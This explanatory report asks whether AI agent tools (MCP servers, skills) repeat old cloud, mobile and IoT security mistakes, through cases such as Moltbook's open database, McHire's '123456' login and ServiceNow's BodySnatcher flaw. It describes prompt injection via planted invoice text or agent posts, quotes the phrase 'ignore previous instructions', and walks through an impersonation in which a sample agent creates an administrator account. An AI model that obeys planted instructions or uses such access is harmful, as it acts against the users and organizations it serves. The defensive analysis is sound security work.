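# Recurring security mistakes in cloud, mobile, connected devices and AI agents

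## The earlier rollouts and the tools that AI agents use

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools, which are functions that do things like read a file, query a database or send an email. To act for someone, an agent needs access to that person's files and accounts, and it often gets this access through third-party software. Cloud services, smartphone apps and internet-connected devices spread under similar conditions. Each reached millions of users with security mistakes that engineers already knew how to avoid: passwords shared by every unit, permissions wider than the task needed, and unchecked third-party add-ons. Agent tools have been spreading since late 2024, and anyone who builds or buys them has to judge whether the same mistakes are coming back.

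### Cloud services, app stores and connected devices

Amazon began renting out storage over the internet in March 2006 and virtual computers that August. A developer with a credit card could now run a company's systems on machines the company never saw. The important change for security was that one access setting could open a folder to everyone online, whereas a carelessly shared folder on an office server was visible only to colleagues. The provider chose the initial settings and the customer's engineers changed them, while the people whose records were stored had no say in the settings or the provider's terms. Under those terms, the customer was at fault if its engineers got a setting wrong. The industry calls this division of duties the shared responsibility model.

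Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and Google followed with Android Market in October. Phone owners could now easily install strangers' software on a device that held their contacts, location and camera. Apple and Google defined the possible permissions and set the rules for admission to their stores, and each developer chose which permissions to request. On Android, until 2015, users had to accept all the permissions an app requested or go without it. When those permissions were too broad, the phone's owner bore the loss, usually in private data and sometimes in charges on the phone bill.

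Connected devices put a networked computer inside things that people treat as appliances, such as cameras, video recorders and thermostats. These devices have no administrator, and many owners never update them. The manufacturer set the password at the factory, often using the same one for a whole product line. The loss could fall on outsiders. A hijacked camera keeps filming, so its owner may notice nothing while it helps to flood websites with traffic and knock them offline.

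### One request, from the model to the accounting service

Suppose the bookkeeper of a small firm gives an agent a PDF from a supplier and types "file this invoice". The firm keeps its books with an online accounting service, which the agent's language model cannot reach by itself. The model takes in text and produces text, so other software has to turn its output into an action.

In many agents, that software follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in November 2024. Its documentation distinguishes a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that the bookkeeper sees, such as Claude Desktop. The server is a program that offers tools, in this case accounting tools. The client is a component of the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host connected to five servers runs five clients.

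The connection exists before the bookkeeper types anything. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, describe the usual arrangement: a configuration file lists the servers, and the host reads it when it runs and connects to each one. The client then requests the server's list of tools. For every tool it receives a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs. The host pools the tools of all its servers and shows them to the model. The accounting server might offer "find supplier", "create bill", "attach document" and "pay bill". From there the request runs as follows:

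1. The host sends the model the bookkeeper's words, the text of the invoice and the list of tools.
2. The model produces a tool call, which consists of the name "create bill" and values for the supplier, the amount and the due date.
3. The host routes the call to the client for the accounting server. The client sends it on together with an access token, a string of characters that stands for the bookkeeper's permission.
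4. The MCP server checks the token and makes the matching request to the accounting service, which records the bill.
5. The result comes back along the same path and the model reads it. The model may then call "attach document" to add the PDF, or tell the bookkeeper that the bill is in the books.

The model never needs a password. It chooses an action, and the token determines whether that action is allowed. But the model bases its choice on what it reads, including the server developer's descriptions and the text of the invoice, and it can mistake a sentence planted there for an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection.

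### Where the token comes from

The token comes from OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to another without sharing a password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the current procedure, which is optional in MCP. The client has no token when it first contacts the accounting server, so the server rejects the request with an error that points to an authorization server, the site that issues tokens. The client opens that site in the bookkeeper's browser. After the bookkeeper signs in and approves the access, the browser passes the client a code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client then sends the token with every request. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to replace expired access tokens without asking the bookkeeper to sign in again.

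A program on a laptop cannot reliably keep a secret, because whoever controls the laptop can extract it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the procedure works around this. For each sign-in, the program generates a one-time value and at first sends only a derived form of it. It sends the original value when it redeems the authorization code, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it.

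Every token has a scope, the set of actions it allows. When the server first refuses a request, it can name the scope the request needs, and the client should then ask for only that scope. If the refusal names none, the client asks for every scope on a list that the server publishes. Under the standard, this list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but the server's operator decides what goes on it. If a later request needs more, the server replies that the scope is insufficient. The client can then request a new token that covers both the old and new scopes, so its permissions can grow over weeks of ordinary use.

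A second token is often needed because an MCP server must accept only tokens issued for itself and must not pass them on. If one company runs the accounting server and another runs the accounting service, the server needs its own authorization at the service. Zhou and colleagues found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 OAuth-based servers they could test end to end. The invoice then depends on two stored tokens, one on the bookkeeper's side and one with the server's operator, whose store may also hold tokens for many other firms.

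All of this presumes a person at a browser. In the August 2026 Model Context Protocol roadmap, the maintainers observe that more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud on behalf of a user who isn't present. They want to give such agents recognized identities in place of "pasted API keys and long-lived tokens". (An API key is a fixed string that a program presents to a service in place of a login.)

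### Local servers, remote servers and skills

The accounting server in the example is remote, so it runs on its operator's machines and clients reach it over the internet. According to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), MCP's designers originally had in mind a single application talking to a server process on the same computer. The host starts such a local server itself and exchanges messages with it directly, without a network.

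Local servers take credentials from their environment, the values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts, instead of using the OAuth procedure. Users commonly write those values into the configuration file that names the server. In a local version of the example, an API key for the accounting service would be stored in a text file on the bookkeeper's laptop. Unless someone restricts its access, a local server can also open any file that the bookkeeper can.

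A remote server is as exposed as an ordinary website and needs the same protections. Anthropic's developer documentation describes three ways its operator can let Claude connect. Each user can sign in through OAuth, an organization's owner can enter one fixed credential that Claude sends with its requests, or the server can require no authentication. The last option is reasonable for a server that offers public weather data, but one that can change a company's financial records has reason to require a login.

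Agents also gain new abilities through skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular task. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic formally introduced the idea in October 2025. According to the Agent Skills documentation, a skill is a folder with one required file, which contains the instructions. At startup the agent loads only the skill's name and description. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running any bundled scripts as needed. The bookkeeper might have a skill for supplier invoices that explains which account each supplier belongs to and how to name the PDF.

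*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found at least one script in 44.1% of the skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for an open-source agent called OpenClaw, and in 12% to 16% of those from three other sources. A skill without scripts is still powerful, because the agent carries out its instructions with whatever tools and tokens it already has. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) concludes that the same text can therefore have different powers on different machines. Browser extensions run inside a sandbox that limits what their code can touch, but *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes both skills and MCP servers with the add-ons whose code runs without a sandbox.

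### Marketplaces and their size

An add-on is any third-party extension of a platform, whether a mobile app, a browser extension, a plugin, a skill or an MCP server. A marketplace is a site or registry from which users or agents install add-ons. The bookkeeper could have found the accounting server in Anthropic's directory or entered its web address. Anthropic reviews servers before adding them to the directory, but doesn't review those that users add by address. A plugin can also install a server and its skills together.

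Many marketplace listings come from the official MCP Registry, which stores descriptions of public servers and leaves ratings and security scans to the marketplaces. Each entry gives a server's description, software packages and network addresses. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) points out that entries do not list the server's tools, so a bookkeeper who looked up the accounting server there could not tell whether it offers "pay bill". Skill marketplaces differ in how much they control. ClawHub reviews uploads and hosts the files itself, while Skills.sh, which is larger, indexes skills stored in other people's code repositories.

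*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) has the largest count of MCP servers so far. They gathered 368,754 valid listings from 17 marketplaces and, after removing duplicates, had 124,267 separate projects with accessible source code. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub in early 2026. That total is probably out of date, since ClawHub alone grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in the 91 days to 22 June.

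Neither number is a count of tools in use. The official registry held 21,643 servers in August 2026, about a sixth of the marketplace figure. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 locally run servers chosen at random from a registry census, and 48.8% completed the opening exchange with a client. Anthropic's reviewed directory has just over 950 servers, which millions of people use every day, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A percentage of "all MCP servers" can therefore describe mostly abandoned experiments, but counting only the popular ones can leave out nearly everything available.

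### The three mistakes, placed on the invoice

A default credential is a password or key that is the same in every copy shipped. The Mirai malware of 2016 spread by trying factory passwords on cameras and recorders. In the invoice example, credentials matter when the client contacts the MCP server and again when the server contacts the accounting service. If the accounting server shipped with a preset key, anyone with another copy of the software could use that key to access this one. A credential can also be missing altogether. If a remote server required no login, anyone who found its address could file bills. The API key in the local version is long-lived and easy to leak, but it is neither a default nor a missing credential, because only the bookkeeper's firm has it.

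Excess permission is granted access that a task does not need. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against the maker of a popular Android flashlight app that passed users' locations to advertisers, although a flashlight app does not need location to work. An AI agent that files an invoice for a bookkeeper needs permission to look up a supplier, create a bill and attach a document. If its token's scope also covers payments, the agent has excess permission, even if it never pays anyone. If the bookkeeper later asks the agent to pay the bill, the same scope becomes necessary, so whether a permission is excessive depends on the task.

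An unchecked add-on is one that users can install even though nobody but its author has examined it. In March 2011 Google removed more than fifty apps from Android Market after researchers found the DroidDream malware in them. The invoice passes through two add-ons, the accounting server and the skill. The server's author wrote both the descriptions the model uses to pick a tool and the code that handles the token. The skill's author wrote instructions that the agent follows with the bookkeeper's access. An unchecked add-on may be harmless. An add-on is flagged if a scanner has marked it, vulnerable if it contains a weakness, and malicious only if someone has confirmed that it was built to do harm.

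## Deciding whether an old mistake has recurred

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, several speakers said people building with AI were repeating their predecessors' mistakes. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) quotes Wendy Nather of the password company 1Password on newcomers "making the same dumb mistakes we made years ago". Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity had just shown how to trick several commercial AI products, said, "It's the '90s all over again." Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security complained that people expect AI to do anything and so give it access to everything.

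In TechNadu's *AI Agents are Recreating the Access Problems that Broke Early Cloud Security*, Shashwat Sehgal, who runs the security vendor P0 Security, compares AI agents with early cloud services. Early cloud teams hurriedly granted permissions far broader than the task required, then spent months or years undoing it. Sehgal sees developers connecting agents to Slack, GitHub and Salesforce in the same way. All four work for companies that sell security products or advice, so they have an interest in raising the alarm, but the claim is specific enough to check.

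The usual reply is that all young software has such mistakes. The best evidence for this long predates AI agents and comes from Steve Christey of MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities. His paper *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities* (2007) draws on more than 25,000 vulnerabilities to describe a product's typical history. Researchers first find obvious flaws in its most important functions. Rushed, incomplete fixes follow, and then researchers find variants of the same flaws. After a systematic clean-up, the remaining flaws take an expert to find. In 2007 the leading web servers had reached the late phases, while much internet telephone software was still in the first two.

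Jamieson O'Reilly is a hacker who has tested the agent OpenClaw and its skill marketplace. In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he said that every flaw he found had affected ordinary software for decades. He also said that agents are at the "early days of the web" stage and that browser security took decades to mature.

A platform may repeat old mistakes because it is young, so the two positions are compatible. They differ over whether its builders could have avoided those mistakes. Without a test fixed in advance, people can cite a leak as proof that an old mistake has recurred or excuse it because the platform is young.

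### Three conditions for a recurrence

A mistake has recurred if the cause is the same as before, a fix was already known, and the new platform shipped without that fix.

An old mistake has recurred only if the cause matches, because different causes can produce the same outcome. Suppose two firms leak their customer files. One left a cloud folder open to everyone, and the other had an agent that followed an instruction planted in an invoice. A login requirement would have prevented the first leak but not the second, because the agent was already logged in. Anyone who counts both as "data leaks" will apply the old remedy where it cannot work. The causes in Sehgal's parallel match only in part. Developers grant agents broad access partly out of haste, as the early cloud teams did, but also, by his own account, because they cannot predict every action an agent may need to take.

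The second condition, that a fix was already known, avoids judging developers by what was learned later. Christey gives the example of format string flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as formatting commands. Developers knew these flaws well by 2007, but the flaws were rare in 2001, and a developer who made the error then had little chance of knowing better. Christey therefore asks for precedent (many others had made the mistake publicly) and documentation (books and articles explained it). Without this condition, problems that nobody yet knows how to solve would count as recurrences, and there would be no remedy to take from the earlier platforms.

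A well-known fix can still be expensive. In January 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) built on Christey's idea in *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities*, which traces a flaw to its root cause and scores each remedy from 1 to 3 on cost, how widely developers know it, and technical feasibility. If the total is 3 or 4, the remedy is considered easy and the flaw unforgivable. Checking a program's inputs scores 3. For passwords written into a product's code, the only listed remedy is secure design, which scores 7, or "hard", although Christey had included such passwords among his candidates for the unforgivable list. Cost affects how much to blame a developer, but leaving out a fix that everyone knew about is still a recurrence, even if the fix was expensive. The NCSC's scores also assume that developers build the remedy in from the start, and it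 warns that adding one later costs far more, which weakens the case for letting a young platform mature before securing it.

The third condition separates the platform's choices from its users'. If a product requires a login and one customer switches it off, the platform has applied the fix and the customer has removed it. Treating both as the platform's mistake would hide whether the vendor or the customer has to act. The mistake must also appear in the new platform itself. Mastercard (2026) quotes its deputy chief security officer, Alissa Abdullah, on companies racing to adopt AI while "still dealing with baseline problems that we still haven't cleaned up". A flaw left over in a company's older systems is a persistent mistake. Agents may make it more dangerous, but the agent platform did not repeat it.

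### Exposed, vulnerable, exploited, harmful

Evidence about a security mistake comes at four levels.

| Level | What someone has to show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | An outsider can reach the service over the internet | Whether it has a weakness |
| Vulnerable | The service contains a weakness that an attacker could use | Whether any attacker has used it |
| Exploited | An attacker has used the weakness | Whether anyone lost by it |
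| Harmful | Someone lost money, privacy or control of an account | How many others did |

A researcher's test can prove that a service is vulnerable, but it isn't an attack. Counting exposed services doesn't show how many are vulnerable or have been attacked. Every public website is exposed, for example, and most are meant to be. A vulnerable service may also not be exposed, such as a local MCP server that has a serious weakness but no connection to the internet. The NCSC has a separate class for "non-exploitable" flaws, which attackers cannot reach or which other protections block.

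Figures that the NCSC reproduces show only a loose link between vulnerability and exploitation. They come from MITRE's 2023 ranking of the 25 most dangerous kinds of weakness, based on 43,996 vulnerability records, and from a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, ranked second but had 4 entries in the catalogue. A memory error called use-after-free ranked fourth and had 44. Missing authorization, where a program never checks whether a user may do what they ask, ranked eleventh and had none, though attackers may have used such flaws without the catalogue recording it.

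Items that a scanner has merely flagged rank below all four levels. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched the posts and comments on Moltbook, a social site for agents, for eight kinds of sensitive text and found 25,376 matches, 8,118 of them from one agent. The matches included mentions of a common configuration file and phrases like "ignore previous instructions", which can also appear in a post that warns about prompt injection. The 572 strings that looked like API keys, from 101 agents, are more worrying, but a string can have the right format without being a working key.

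### Moltbook's open database

On 28 January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, where AI agents post and comment while people watch. Schlicht said he had not written any of its code. An AI wrote it from his description, a practice called vibe coding. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents had registered within 72 hours.

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a hosted database service. A visitor's browser needs a key to fetch that data, and Supabase provides one that is safe to publish if the site's developer also sets rules for which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz reports that its researchers found the key in the site's code within minutes and could then read and change the entire database. The database held 1.5 million tokens, each of which gave control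 of one agent's account, along with 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of the conversations contained keys to OpenAI's services.

O'Reilly found the same hole independently, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made it public. The day before he found it, he had offered Schlicht help with an earlier flaw, and Schlicht replied, "I'm just going to give everything to AI." Schlicht did not comment to reporters, but he later asked O'Reilly for help, and Schlicht's team worked with Wiz. They closed the database a little over three hours after Wiz's first message, in four rounds of fixes. The first fixes stopped outsiders from reading private tables but not from rewriting posts, so the team needed another round. Li reports that the site went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's token before it reopened on 3 February.

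Moltbook meets all three conditions. Strangers could open its database because nobody had restricted access to it, the same cause as with the open cloud folders of the 2000s and 2010s. The fix was known and small. O'Reilly said that two database commands would have protected the tokens. Supabase offered this protection, but Moltbook went live without it, so Moltbook repeated the mistake, not Supabase. This was not a case of default credentials, because the published key was specific to Moltbook and was never a secret.

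The fault was in the ordinary website, so an attacker would not have had to fool a language model or tamper with an MCP server or a skill. Collin Spears of the software security company Black Duck, quoted in Reworked, called it an identity breach rather than an AI breach. The agents did change the possible damage. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that someone with a stolen token could plant instructions in an agent's past posts, which the agent would read on its next visit and might follow. Wiz and O'Reilly proved that the site was vulnerable, but neither reported finding an attack by anyone else. Moltbook is therefore good evidence of how people build websites for agents, but it reveals little about the tools that agents call.

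### The "123456" login at McHire

McHire is the recruiting site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants chat with a bot called Olivia, made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025 security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the site, and they describe what they found in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*. They noticed a small login link for Paradox staff, typed "123456" as both username and password, and became administrators of a test restaurant.

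This gave them no real applicants' data, because the restaurant's employees all worked for Paradox. They then applied for one of its test jobs and saw that the site fetched each application by number, theirs being about 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, the site returned a stranger's name and contact details, along with a token for logging in as that person, without checking whether their account was allowed to see the record. Security engineers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR, the term used in the title.

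Carroll and Curry reported both problems on 30 June, and the password stopped working within two hours. Paradox accepted responsibility in its reply, *Responsible Security Update* (2025). It said that the account had an old password, that nobody had logged in to it since 2019, and that it should have been shut down. It also said that the researchers had downloaded seven chat records, five of them with personal details, and that nobody else had used the account. McDonald's said it was disappointed in Paradox and had demanded an immediate fix, according to *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today* in Communications of the ACM.

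Paradox also said that no other client was affected, but Krebs on Security (2025) reported that malware on a Paradox developer's computer had stolen hundreds of passwords. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for accounts at several large clients, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked. The company had announced in 2019 that it had passed two well-known security audits. Its annual penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, later missed the forgotten account.

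Carroll and Curry found the password "123456" on a single test account that nobody had retired. They and most coverage call it a default credential, but it was a guessable password on one account, not one set in every copy of a product. The developer's reused password was closer to a default, though it was one person's habit rather than a factory setting. Guessable passwords and unretired accounts are old mistakes with known remedies, such as single sign-on and regular reviews of dormant accounts. The missing check on applicants' records was also an old mistake, and it did more damage, because with that check in place the password would have given access only to a test restaurant.

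Both McHire flaws therefore count as recurrences of old website mistakes, but neither was in the chatbot, Olivia. Carroll and Curry tried prompt injection on Olivia and failed. The bot seemed to be limited to set replies, and if so, it was hardly an agent. The test account also dates from 2019, five years before agent tools began to spread. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists the case, and a tally that includes it counts leaks at companies that sell AI, whatever the cause.

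### Comparing counts from two platforms

The headline figures of 1.5 million tokens at Moltbook and 64 million applicants at McHire count different things, and neither counts people, so they don't show that the second leak was about forty times as large. Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind Moltbook's agents, an average of 88 agents each. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, adds that a Wiz researcher had directed his own agent to register a million of the accounts. The McHire figure matches the sequential number on the researchers' own application. Paradox says most of those chat records were not tied to a candidate and held no personal information, but it did not say how many did.

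The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between whole platforms. If a scan found 1,000 MCP servers with some weakness, that would be 4.6% of the 21,643 servers in the official registry, or 0.8% of the 124,267 projects that Tang and colleagues gathered from marketplaces. Comparing either figure with one for cameras or phone apps requires using similar methods to find the weakness and counting weak units per thousand that could have had it. Christey warned against raw vulnerability counts because popular software attracts more and better researchers and vendors differ in what they disclose. A high count may therefore reflect attention more than bad code.

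The comparison should also account for age, because the argument that these mistakes reflect the platforms' youth is partly a prediction. If agent tools are following the usual history, their rate of old mistakes should resemble that of cloud services or app stores at the same age, and it should fall as the platforms mature. A higher rate at the same age, for mistakes whose fixes were available from the first day, would support Nather and Bargury's view.

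## Checking for passwords and keys that installations share

An attacker who finds a default credential can use it to get into every installation. The long-standing remedy is to give each installation its own secret. A reviewer has to check whether the product's maker did that, and whether any shared secret still gives access to anything.

### Mirai's list of factory passwords

The Mirai malware turned connected devices into a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker controls. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes how an infected device contacted random internet addresses to find others that accepted remote logins. When one answered, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs, chosen at random from a list of 62. If a pair worked, a separate program logged in and installed the malware, and the new device began searching too.

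Mirai's short list of passwords was enough because a few manufacturers had made a large share of the vulnerable devices. The researchers matched many of the passwords to products, including Dahua and Axis cameras, ZTE routers, and Panasonic and Xerox printers. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, and the number of infected devices stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 through September 2016.

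The botnet peaked at 600,000 devices in late November, but not all of them were infected through default passwords. A few days earlier, a variant of Mirai had begun to exploit a flaw in the remote management of home routers, and exploiting it required no password. The earlier plateau is therefore a better measure of infections through default passwords. Counting internet addresses would have overstated the botnet's size far more, because providers keep reassigning them. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai's probes come from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, about ninety times the peak, so they instead counted the machines that were probing at the start of each hour.

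Manufacturers had been warned about default passwords. The malware BASHLITE had already spread with 6 usernames and 14 passwords, and the Carna botnet had taken over 420,000 devices through default credentials. In a 2017 test by the SANS Internet Storm Center, a person or program logged in to a video recorder with its default password about every two minutes. Lawmakers in California and Britain later banned such passwords, but attackers still try them. Thorman (2026), in *When your IoT Device Logs in as Admin, It's too Late!*, counted 44,269 failed and 1,286 successful logins on a decoy server in eight days of January 2026. A decoy accepts whatever passwords its operator chooses, so the success rate does not apply to real devices, but the number of attempts does show how often attackers are likely to try a new product with a factory password once it goes online.

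### Keys inside mobile apps

On phones, the shared secret was more often a key that a developer had left in an app's code. Every copy of the app contains the same key, and anyone can download one and take it apart. *Web APIs in Android through the Lens of Security* (2020) describes how a tool called CredMiner searched more than 36,500 Android apps for keys to email services and Amazon's cloud. More than half of the apps using these services contained the developer's credentials, and over 77% of the credentials still worked.

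A key stored in an app gives access to the developer's account with another company, rather than to the owner's device as a factory password does. The developer may face the bill for misuse, but the account can also hold the data of everyone who uses the app. In 2014, Columbia University's *PlayDrone* project found that login keys in Google Play apps gave outsiders access to user data on Amazon's cloud and Facebook. The usual remedy is to keep the key on the developer's own server and have the app send its requests there.

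### BodySnatcher: one secret for every ServiceNow customer

ServiceNow sells software that large organizations use to run help desks and other internal services. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported a flaw in it that let someone with no account act as any employee of a ServiceNow customer. He named the flaw BodySnatcher, and it is listed publicly as CVE-2025-12420.

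ServiceNow has a chatbot, Virtual Agent, that employees can also reach from programs like Slack and Microsoft Teams. Before accepting a message from one of these programs, ServiceNow checks that the program has the right secret and identifies the employee who is writing. When ServiceNow added AI agents to the product, it set up new connections so that outside agents could talk to its own, and both checks on those connections were weak.

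Every customer's installation used the same secret, so anyone who learned it from one could send messages to any other where the new connections were active. The secret alone gave no special powers, because ServiceNow still treated the sender as an unknown outsider. But the connections also linked senders to employee accounts automatically. They required only an email address as proof of identity, not a password or a second factor such as a code from the employee's phone. An outsider who had the secret and supplied an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator for the rest of the conversation.

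Costello judged that these two faults alone carried little risk. An impostor could have sent the support staff a request in a colleague's name, but would not have received the replies. The AI agents made the impersonation far more useful. ServiceNow supplied customers with sample agents, one of which could create records in any table, including those that list users and their roles. In his demonstration, Costello had this agent create a new account and make it an administrator. The agent asked the person in the conversation to confirm each change beforehand, so the impostor could approve them. The attack worked even if the customer had not put the agent into service, as long as it was switched on.

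AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow fixed the installations it hosts, replaced the secret and removed the sample agent. Customers who run the software themselves had to install an update. The public record is dated 12 January 2026 and gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a note listing exploitation as "none".

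No attack is known, but attacks might have been hard to notice. Costello told TechInformed that the logs of conversations with an agent do not show whether the user was an impostor. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address or a new account with an outside email. Costello also said that all ServiceNow customers had been at risk, but his own write-up limits the flaw to particular versions of two applications, and the full attack to installations with the AI agents application. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, so its description of BodySnatcher as the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found deserves some caution.

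BodySnatcher meets the three conditions for a recurrence: it had the same cause as Mirai's spread, a secret shared by every installation; the remedy had been public for years; and ServiceNow shipped the connections without it. Accepting an email address as proof of identity was a separate mistake, and a second factor would have stopped the impersonation even with the secret exposed. GCVE files the case under "execution with unnecessary privileges" and does not mention the shared secret, so a researcher who counted default credentials by category would miss the clearest example in agent software.

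### How to run the check

The most direct test is to set up two fresh copies of the product under separate accounts, change nothing, and compare every password, key and token in them. A value that appears in both is a default credential, unless it is meant to be public, as Moltbook's database key was. If the product hides its stored secrets, the reviewer can try to connect to one test copy with the secret issued for the other. Testing two copies of the ServiceNow application this way would have revealed the problem, even to a reviewer who didn't know how the AI agents worked.

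Passwords and keys that differ between installations can still be easy to guess, for example if the software derives them from a serial number or the installation date. The reviewer therefore also needs to read the code that generates them or ask the vendor how it works. The reviewer has to repeat the comparison when a product gains new features, because these can introduce a shared secret, as happened with an added ServiceNow application. A customer of a remote MCP server cannot inspect the operator's files, but can open two accounts and compare the credentials each receives.

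To learn whose account a shared key opens, or whether it opens anything, the reviewer has to go beyond comparing installations and search the code, the configuration files and, in a skill, the written instructions for strings in the format of a key. Many of the matches are harmless. *Security Analysis of Top-Ranked mHealth Fitness Apps* (2024) found keys in all ten of the apps it examined, which together had more than 237 million downloads. But the keys it found for Firebase, a Google service that stores data for apps, do not authorize access to anything. Reporting that all ten apps leak keys would therefore be accurate but give a buyer almost no useful information.

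The remaining step is to try the key, with its owner's permission and a request that changes nothing. *Measuring the Leakage and Exploitability of Authentication Secrets in Super-apps* (2023) did this on a large scale for mini-apps, small programs that run inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The researchers had already found secrets in the code of 36,425 mini-apps. When they used these secrets to request access tokens again in March 2023, 99.6% still worked. A key that fails for a tester may still work for someone inside the developer's network. One developer in a smaller sample had left the secret in the code but restricted the network addresses that could use it.

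### What searches of agent software find

The largest search of skills suggests that this mistake does not recur widely. Holzbauer and colleagues looked for keys in their 238,180 skills, tested those they could, and report that 12 worked, about one per 20,000 skills, although their breakdown by service adds up to 14. Most gave access to paid AI services such as NVIDIA's, ElevenLabs's and Google's Gemini, where a thief could run up charges for the owner. A few gave access to databases.

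Most skills contain no scripts, which lowers the rate compared with software alone. But even if all 12 keys had been in skills with scripts, the rate among those skills would be roughly one in 3,000. CredMiner's rate was more than one in two, though only among apps that used particular services. Ordinary websites are a closer comparison. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 working keys on 10 million popular sites, or about one for every 5,700 sites. About half of the exposed keys were gone within two weeks of the researchers' warnings. The studies looked for keys to different services, so the ratios are only a rough guide, but they give no indication that skills are worse than websites.

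Holzbauer and colleagues suggest that skill authors are more careful because most skills are on GitHub, where authors know that strangers can read them. App developers could more easily imagine that nobody would look inside their apps. If that explanation is right, the low rate may not extend to agent software whose code is private. The rate also depends heavily on whether the keys are tested. An earlier scan of 3,984 skills by the security company Snyk, which the same paper cites, put 36.8% in a group with lesser weaknesses "like hard-coded API keys or insecure credential handling". That group includes more than embedded keys, and the figure counts flagged skills, not working keys.

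Agents also write software, and could repeat the mistake in other people's products. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala) examined 4,022 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from coding agents such as Copilot, Claude Code and Devin. Two language models searched the added lines of high-risk files for signs of weak security and flagged 38.9% of the pull requests. Only 294 of the 8,701 flags concerned secrets, and most of the rest concerned software components without a fixed version. Of the 272 suspected secrets that remained after further checks, 74 were genuine, working credentials.

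People introduced 50 of the 74 leaked secrets (67.6%) and agents introduced 24 (32.4%). Both appear in the sample because people can add their own changes to an agent's pull request. These figures are shares of the leaked secrets, not rates per line written, so they don't show that agents are more careful. If agents wrote most of the lines, which is likely in pull requests they opened, then people leaked secrets at a much higher rate. But people are also more likely to have a real key and paste it in. The study is better evidence on how often review catches leaked secrets, since reviewers and security tools commented on only 14 of the 74.

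These secrets are weak evidence that the mistake has recurred. Developers put working keys into code long before agents existed, and most of the secrets in the sample came from people. The 24 that agents introduced show that a coding agent can make the same mistake. Sakib and colleagues do not establish how many of the keys shipped in a finished product, where every installation would share them.

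For MCP servers the evidence points the other way, but nobody has quantified it. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and reported 68 vulnerabilities to their developers. Some servers relied on a fixed token, and those in the reports "frequently exhibited predictable or empty token values". An empty token works like a missing login. A predictable one could be a default that came with the software, as at ServiceNow, or a poor choice by one operator, as at McHire. Padilla does not say how many servers had such tokens or which kind they were. He worked alone, and 49 of the 68 reports were still confidential when he wrote, so other researchers could not yet check them.

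Padilla compares exposed MCP servers with the devices that Mirai hijacked and calls the servers the more serious problem because many let a caller run commands on the machine. Mirai's operators could also run commands, which is how they installed their malware. The more important difference is that Mirai relied on large numbers of identical devices, made by a few manufacturers and left online for years. Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers, and 41.6% of those he found on 21 July had vanished three days later. An attacker with a list of 62 tokens would have fewer targets, and many would disappear before a second attempt. That protection would weaken if one vendor's server became as common as Dahua's cameras and shipped with the same token in every copy.

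## Counting agent services that answer without a login

Some services require no password, so an attacker needs only the address. Researchers counted such services in the early years of the cloud, and now count MCP servers and AI agents that are open in the same way. Their totals range from a few hundred to hundreds of thousands, largely because different researchers count different things.

### Open databases and public storage

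MongoDB is a database program that many companies run on rented cloud machines. Older versions accepted connections from any network address and, by default, required no password. In late December 2016, attackers began deleting the contents of these databases and leaving notes inside them that demanded payment in bitcoin. The notes allowed two researchers, Victor Gevers and Niall Merrigan, to count the victims, and their public tally passed 27,000 databases by 9 January 2017. Victims who paid often got nothing back because many of the attackers had kept no copy of the data.

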